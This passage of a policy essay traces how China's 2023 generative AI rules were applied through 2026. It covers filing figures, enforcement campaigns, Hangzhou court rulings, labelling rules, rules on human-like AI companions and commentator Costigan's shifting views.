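The revision also gives reason to qualify Costigan's remark that the careers of most Chinese officials depend more on domestic control than on beating the United States. The remark describes the CAC well, but it is less obviously true of officials in the science and industry ministries, whose job is to make Chinese technology succeed.

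### Competing readings of Beijing's priorities

The simplest explanation for the changes is that the regulator lost an argument. *China's censors back down on generative AI*, published by MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, ranks the rules among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history. In its account, the regulator had begun regulating a field in which China competes intensely with the United States, and its habit of putting security first clashed with the leadership's ambitions. The research exemption, the softer duties on data and the dropped deadline all support this explanation, because each removed something that experts or companies had complained about.

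It is less clear how far the CAC backed down. Su Yu, a professor at the People's Public Security University, had complained that the draft imposed six overlapping layers of control: limits on output, limits on training data, producer liability, user reports, disclosure, and the older filing rules. All six survive in some form in the final rules. MERICS itself expected the CAC to stay wary of chatbots for the general public.

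Zhang goes further than MERICS and argues that the rules were meant to help the industry. The economy was weak, and youth unemployment had passed 20 percent in June. The technology crackdown of 2020 to 2022 had wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of China's big technology companies, and investors needed a reason to return. Jia and Wang report that Premier Li Qiang met the leading internet companies the day before the rules were published, which fits her argument. In a column carried by the Taipei Times, Zhang predicted that the rules would help Chinese AI companies more than they hindered them, at least in the short term. She expected Chinese courts and agencies to treat these companies leniently while their American rivals dealt with copyright suits and European privacy investigations.

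Costigan's best evidence is Articles 3, 5 and 6 and the omission of copyright. But her case rests on signals, and she admits that an "interim" text is a weak commitment. The comparison with Western companies is also incomplete, because OpenAI did not need government approval of its chatbot's politics before launching in the United States. Zhang replies, in effect, that companies as rich as Baidu could afford approval. That reply leaves out smaller companies with a public chatbot, which face the same assessment with fewer lawyers.

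Abiri and Huang reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They read the Interim Measures as a deliberate decision to slow generative AI down, mainly for domestic political reasons. The clauses on banned content, producer responsibility, reporting and foreign services support their claim about political motives, as does Article 17, which reserves the heaviest scrutiny for services that can influence public opinion. Some of their other evidence is weaker. For example, they list the duty to prevent over-reliance as a precaution for users in general, but the final text limits it to minors.

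The final rules offer less evidence of an intended slowdown. If Beijing had wanted less generative AI, it would have had little reason to exempt laboratories and in-house systems or to promise companies shared computing power. Abiri and Huang cite a Politburo meeting that urged officials to avoid AI's risks, but by their own summary it also urged them to keep using the technology for growth. They are right that the leadership was cautious about what the public would read, but nothing in the rules extends that caution to models in general.

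Zhang calls the result a "bifurcated approach" of strict information control and industry-friendly regulation, which describes the clauses better than either a retreat or a planned slowdown. The two aims hardly conflict in a hospital's records system or a factory's design software, and the July text mostly lets developers build such systems freely. They do conflict in a chatbot open to the public, where the drafters made concessions on accuracy, deadlines and fines but kept the political bans and the official review.

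## From August 2023 to 2026: how the rules were applied and what Costigan wrote

The Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023, did not explain how a company could show that its chatbot upheld the core socialist values. A national committee on cybersecurity standards partly addressed this on 29 February 2024, when it issued the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services*. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the document mainly covers training data security, model security, the safeguards a provider needs and how the security assessment is conducted.

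According to *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, a summary of a *WIRED* story, a company whose service could sway public opinion must submit detailed documents with its application showing how its product avoids 31 categories of risk, including discrimination, psychological harm and violations of core socialist values. Engineers can write questions for each category and count how often the model's answers fail, but officials still decide what counts as a failure.

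### Filing, registration and the first penalties

Analysts disagree about whether this procedure amounts to a licence. The newsletter ChinaTalk describes the dispute in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, while Sheehan concluded essentially the opposite.

The CAC's current practice is compatible with both views. A company with its own model files with the national CAC, while a company whose app calls a model that someone else has already filed only registers with the local office. The travel agency with a booking assistant built on Baidu's model would therefore have to register locally at most. Local offices also run the assessments for filing, and their rigour varies by province, according to Zilan Qian's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026),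 a study for the Oxford China Policy Lab.

The totals have grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) gives the figures for 2024, and its *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives those for 2025. The latest figures are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on 20 November.

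| Date | Services filed with the national CAC | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Of these services, 64 completed filing before 2024 and 497 did so in the first ten months of 2026. The procedure has not kept out large numbers of companies. But the totals exclude applicants that the CAC turned away and companies that gave up, so they don't measure how strict the review is.

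Enforcement has mostly come through campaigns. According to Linklaters' *China dual track AIGC labelling and latest AI regulatory development*, the CAC began a three-month nationwide campaign in April 2025 against non-compliant AI products, poor management of training data, weak security, AI-generated rumours and violations of minors' rights. Qian says the regulator also uses such campaigns to check whether providers have completed their filings and assessments. The authorities treated foreign services more bluntly. In 2023 they told Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms and ordered Apple to remove about a hundred generative AI apps from its Chinese app store.

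### The Hangzhou courts

Courts have also begun to settle questions that the Interim Measures left open, especially in Hangzhou, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based. In August 2025 the city's Intermediate People's Court issued opinions calling for clear standards on copyright, trade secrets and ethical limits in AI. It warned companies against using "technological neutrality" to justify ignoring risks to the public, according to MLex's *Hangzhou court's new guidelines target IP challenges in AI development* (2025).

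The following month Costigan published *Every Great Tech Hub Needs Regulation*, in which she described Hangzhou's courts as trying to control generative AI while encouraging its local development. The title restates her 2023 view that regulation is part of technological competition, but her focus had moved from the CAC's wording to judges. She had discussed differences between American and Chinese AI policy in an August 2024 interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, and she returned to legal questions in December 2025 with an essay on generative AI and copyright in China.

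A Hangzhou case decided after her post bears on the dispute over "effective measures" for accuracy. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and got the wrong campus address. When the user objected, the chatbot repeated the error. It also generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if the answer proved wrong and a suggestion to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued, and the court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Liang, in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, explains that courts now ask whether the provider was at fault, a test she considers consistent with the Interim Measures.

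The ruling supports Zhang's reading that a provider complies if it takes proper care, over Abiri and Huang's suggestion that compliance depends on results. But it does so only for damages claims. It does not stop the CAC from applying a stricter test when it inspects a company, and the case concerned a campus address, not a political answer.

In another Hangzhou case, a company argued that AI could now do much of the work of a man who supervised quality control for a language model, offered him a lower-paid job and dismissed him when he refused it. The court found the dismissal illegal. In a similar Beijing case, an arbitration commission held that adopting AI was a voluntary business decision, not an unforeseeable shock. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) sees in these cases the beginnings of a legal approach to AI and employment. The decisions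 protect people against companies, like the rules Costigan valued in 2023, but they applied ordinary labour law rather than the Interim Measures.

### Labels that viewers see and labels that they don't

Costigan included the clause on labelling synthetic content among those she would keep. The CAC and three other agencies expanded the labelling rules in the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which took effect on 1 September 2025 alongside a mandatory national standard. Qian describes two kinds of label. A visible label, such as a watermark, is required where content might confuse the public, and the standard specifies details such as its width. An invisible label in the metadata of every generated file gives the provider's name or code, an identification number and information about the content's origin.

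Social media platforms must read the invisible label and add a visible one if it shows that the content is synthetic. They must also label content that users declare to be AI-generated and content that their own software flags as possibly AI-generated. A user may ask a provider for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

The invisible label complicates Costigan's sorting of protective and controlling clauses, because it helps platforms warn viewers about a faked video and also helps the authorities find out who made it. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau, presents identifying the maker as a purpose of the system. In a February 2026 article, summarised in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, he says labels should show, among other things, who generated the content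 and where it came from.

The labels are easy to remove. A screenshot removes the invisible one, and sellers on Taobao offer tools that remove the visible one. ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina puts watermarks on the output of free users but not subscribers. When labels are missing, platforms have to rely on detection software, which works badly on material that is only partly AI-generated. Qian cites commercial detectors that scored 91 percent on images made entirely by AI and 55 percent on real images with AI edits. Detectors also mistake human work for AI output, and some digital artists now livestream their work to prove they drew it.

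On 12 February 2026, the CAC announced the results of several investigations into unlabelled content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that regulators had by then penalised thousands of accounts. In April the CAC punished three platforms with measures such as warnings and orders to correct the problem, and also penalised the individuals responsible (China Daily, 2026). These sanctions are mild, and enforcement is small relative to the volume of content. One campaign removed 960,000 items of all kinds in two months, equal to less than 1 percent of the number of videos that people in China upload in a single day.

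Two weeks after the February announcement, Costigan published a post titled *Will Beijing Win its War Against AI Slop?* She wrote that slop, meaning mass-produced, low-quality AI content, "is by nature in tension with a controlled cyberspace". She treats the campaign against AI-generated content as part of the party's wider control of the internet, which fits the tracing function better than her 2023 account of labels did.

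However, officials also have reason to tolerate much of what the rules forbid. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* points out that Beijing promotes AI video as a source of growth in online shopping and entertainment, and that the government produces slop itself.

Costigan predicted in 2023 that vague offences would lead to selective enforcement. The enforcement record supports her prediction, but for a different reason. The labelling standard is precise enough to specify the width of a watermark, yet most breaches go unpunished because nobody can catch them all. Qian concludes that regulators mainly want to keep non-compliance within a tolerable range and use recurring campaigns as a deterrent. Officials would still choose whom to pursue if the rules were drafted more clearly. The record also casts doubt on Costigan's description of the earlier Chinese rules as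 "enforceable", at least where they depend on detecting synthetic content.

### Human-like AI and the return of the addiction clause

The Interim Measures told providers to prevent minors from becoming over-reliant on generative AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that this instruction lacked detail and was not enforced. On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for "anthropomorphic" services, such as companion chatbots that talk to a user like a friend or lover. Carnegie describes the draft as the first time China applied to AI the methods it had developed against video game and internet addiction.

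The draft required providers to tell users they were dealing with AI at login and again every two hours, or when users showed signs of overdependence, according to Insurance Journal's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025). It covered services for the public in mainland China, but not in-house systems or products for users abroad, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The CAC issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. One human-like service was among the 133 that completed filing in September and October.

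Costigan wrote about the draft on the day it came out, in *Use Generative AI; Don't Let It (Ab)use You*. She described it as tackling "addiction" to "human-like" products (her quotation marks). In February 2026 she compared how well the American and Chinese internets protect children. Both subjects follow from her 2023 approval of the clauses on minors and manipulation. The draft also restored some of the protection against over-reliance that adults lost in the July 2023 revision, but only for human-like services.

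The draft again combined protective and political clauses. It required both human-like services and, under Article 10, their training data to conform to core socialist values, as CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* reports.

### No general law, and a disagreement about general AI

The human-like rules continued China's practice of regulating each technology separately. Legal 500 argues that this lets regulators respond faster than a single comprehensive law would. China had not adopted such a law by mid-2026, although groups of legal scholars had written three drafts. The drafts address two questions that the Interim Measures avoided.

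One question is how to divide liability between a model's developer and the companies that build on it. The China University of Political Science and Law's draft would make the developer fully liable alongside the others if it knew or should have known of misuse. Nanjing University's draft would divide liability by fault, control and contribution to the harm. The other question is whether companies may train on copyrighted works. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' draft would let them do so without permission if they paid and let authors opt out. ChinaFile's contributor calls the drafts' prospects uncertain but notes that a 2019 expert draft resembled parts of the data protection law China adopted in 2021. The professor who led that draft took part in the whole legislative process.

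In May 2025, Costigan contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* on a Politburo study session about AI. She noted that Xi wanted AI to bring a "paradigm shift" in science, and found that party media used the phrase for industrial upgrading and administrative law as well as new kinds of models. From this she inferred that officials were "tacitly supportive" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. She rejected the assumption that the party would block AGI out of fear of losing control.

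Her evidence was thin, since the official report of the session did not mention AGI. Toner, in the same forum, took the omission as a sign that such ideas did not especially interest the Politburo. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought Beijing hoped to win through adoption and was not racing towards AGI. Costigan's *AGI Later, AI Prudence Now*, from March 2026, was closer to Loke's position, holding that Beijing "is not on board with the race to AGI, however defined". This did not contradict her earlier view, since a government can welcome AGI without hurrying towards it, but her emphasis had shifted from support to caution.

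The larger change is from her 2023 Asia Society paper, which attributed the wording of the rules to Xi's determination to prevent any rival centre of power. Taken strictly, that explanation implies that the party would suppress a machine more capable than its officials. In the forum, she instead expected the party to promote the technology and look for new ways to govern it. Her argument about patriarchy does not appear in the forum.

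### Did the rules hold Chinese AI back?

In December 2025 Costigan wrote that China was AI firms' "preferred excuse" for playing down safety, and asked how long "but China" would work as an argument against regulation. This restates her 2023 advice to Washington, and she still does not trust companies to police themselves. The excuse is weaker if China regulates its own companies heavily and they remain competitive.

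China's generative AI industry did not stall under the rules. ChinaFile's editors, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, give American companies only a narrow lead and consider Chinese firms arguably ahead in industrial use. DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 World AI Conference describes American policymakers' alarm when the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Some observers had expected the rules to do serious damage. Ciel Qi argued in *AI in Chains* that they could stall the development of generative AI in China, and quoted an anonymous writer who thought "confused and overbearing" regulation was already slowing its spread.

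This is good evidence against the stronger forecasts, but Chinese companies might have advanced faster without the rules. American chip controls were also slowing these companies at the time. One ChinaFile contributor disputes the premise, arguing that the gap in capability is widening and that Chinese laboratories still take their direction from Silicon Valley. The Interim Measures' exemption for research may also explain part of the result.

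Political control has had a clearer effect on answers. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reproduces a post by Taiwan's foreign ministry about a report from the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to the post, DeepSeek alters or suppresses its output on sensitive topics such as Taiwan in 85 percent of cases. Both the ministry and the committee oppose Beijing, and the figure depends on which questions the committee asked. It also doesn't cover requests for recipes or computer code, which make up much of what people want from a chatbot. Still, the result is what one would expect from the ban on separatist content.

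The issue now extends beyond China because developers elsewhere build on Chinese models. Beijing is also seeking the leadership in AI governance that Costigan warned about in 2023, and by July 2026 it was founding a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that earlier Chinese efforts of this kind had not been very successful, and that she would wait to see which countries joined.

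Costigan argued in the same forum that China's offers would probably carry weight in countries without leading AI laboratories of their own, whatever Washington thought of them. But she doubted that Beijing would put its promises of cultural diversity ahead of its political preferences. For example, she found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data and minority languages to depend less on Chinese models.
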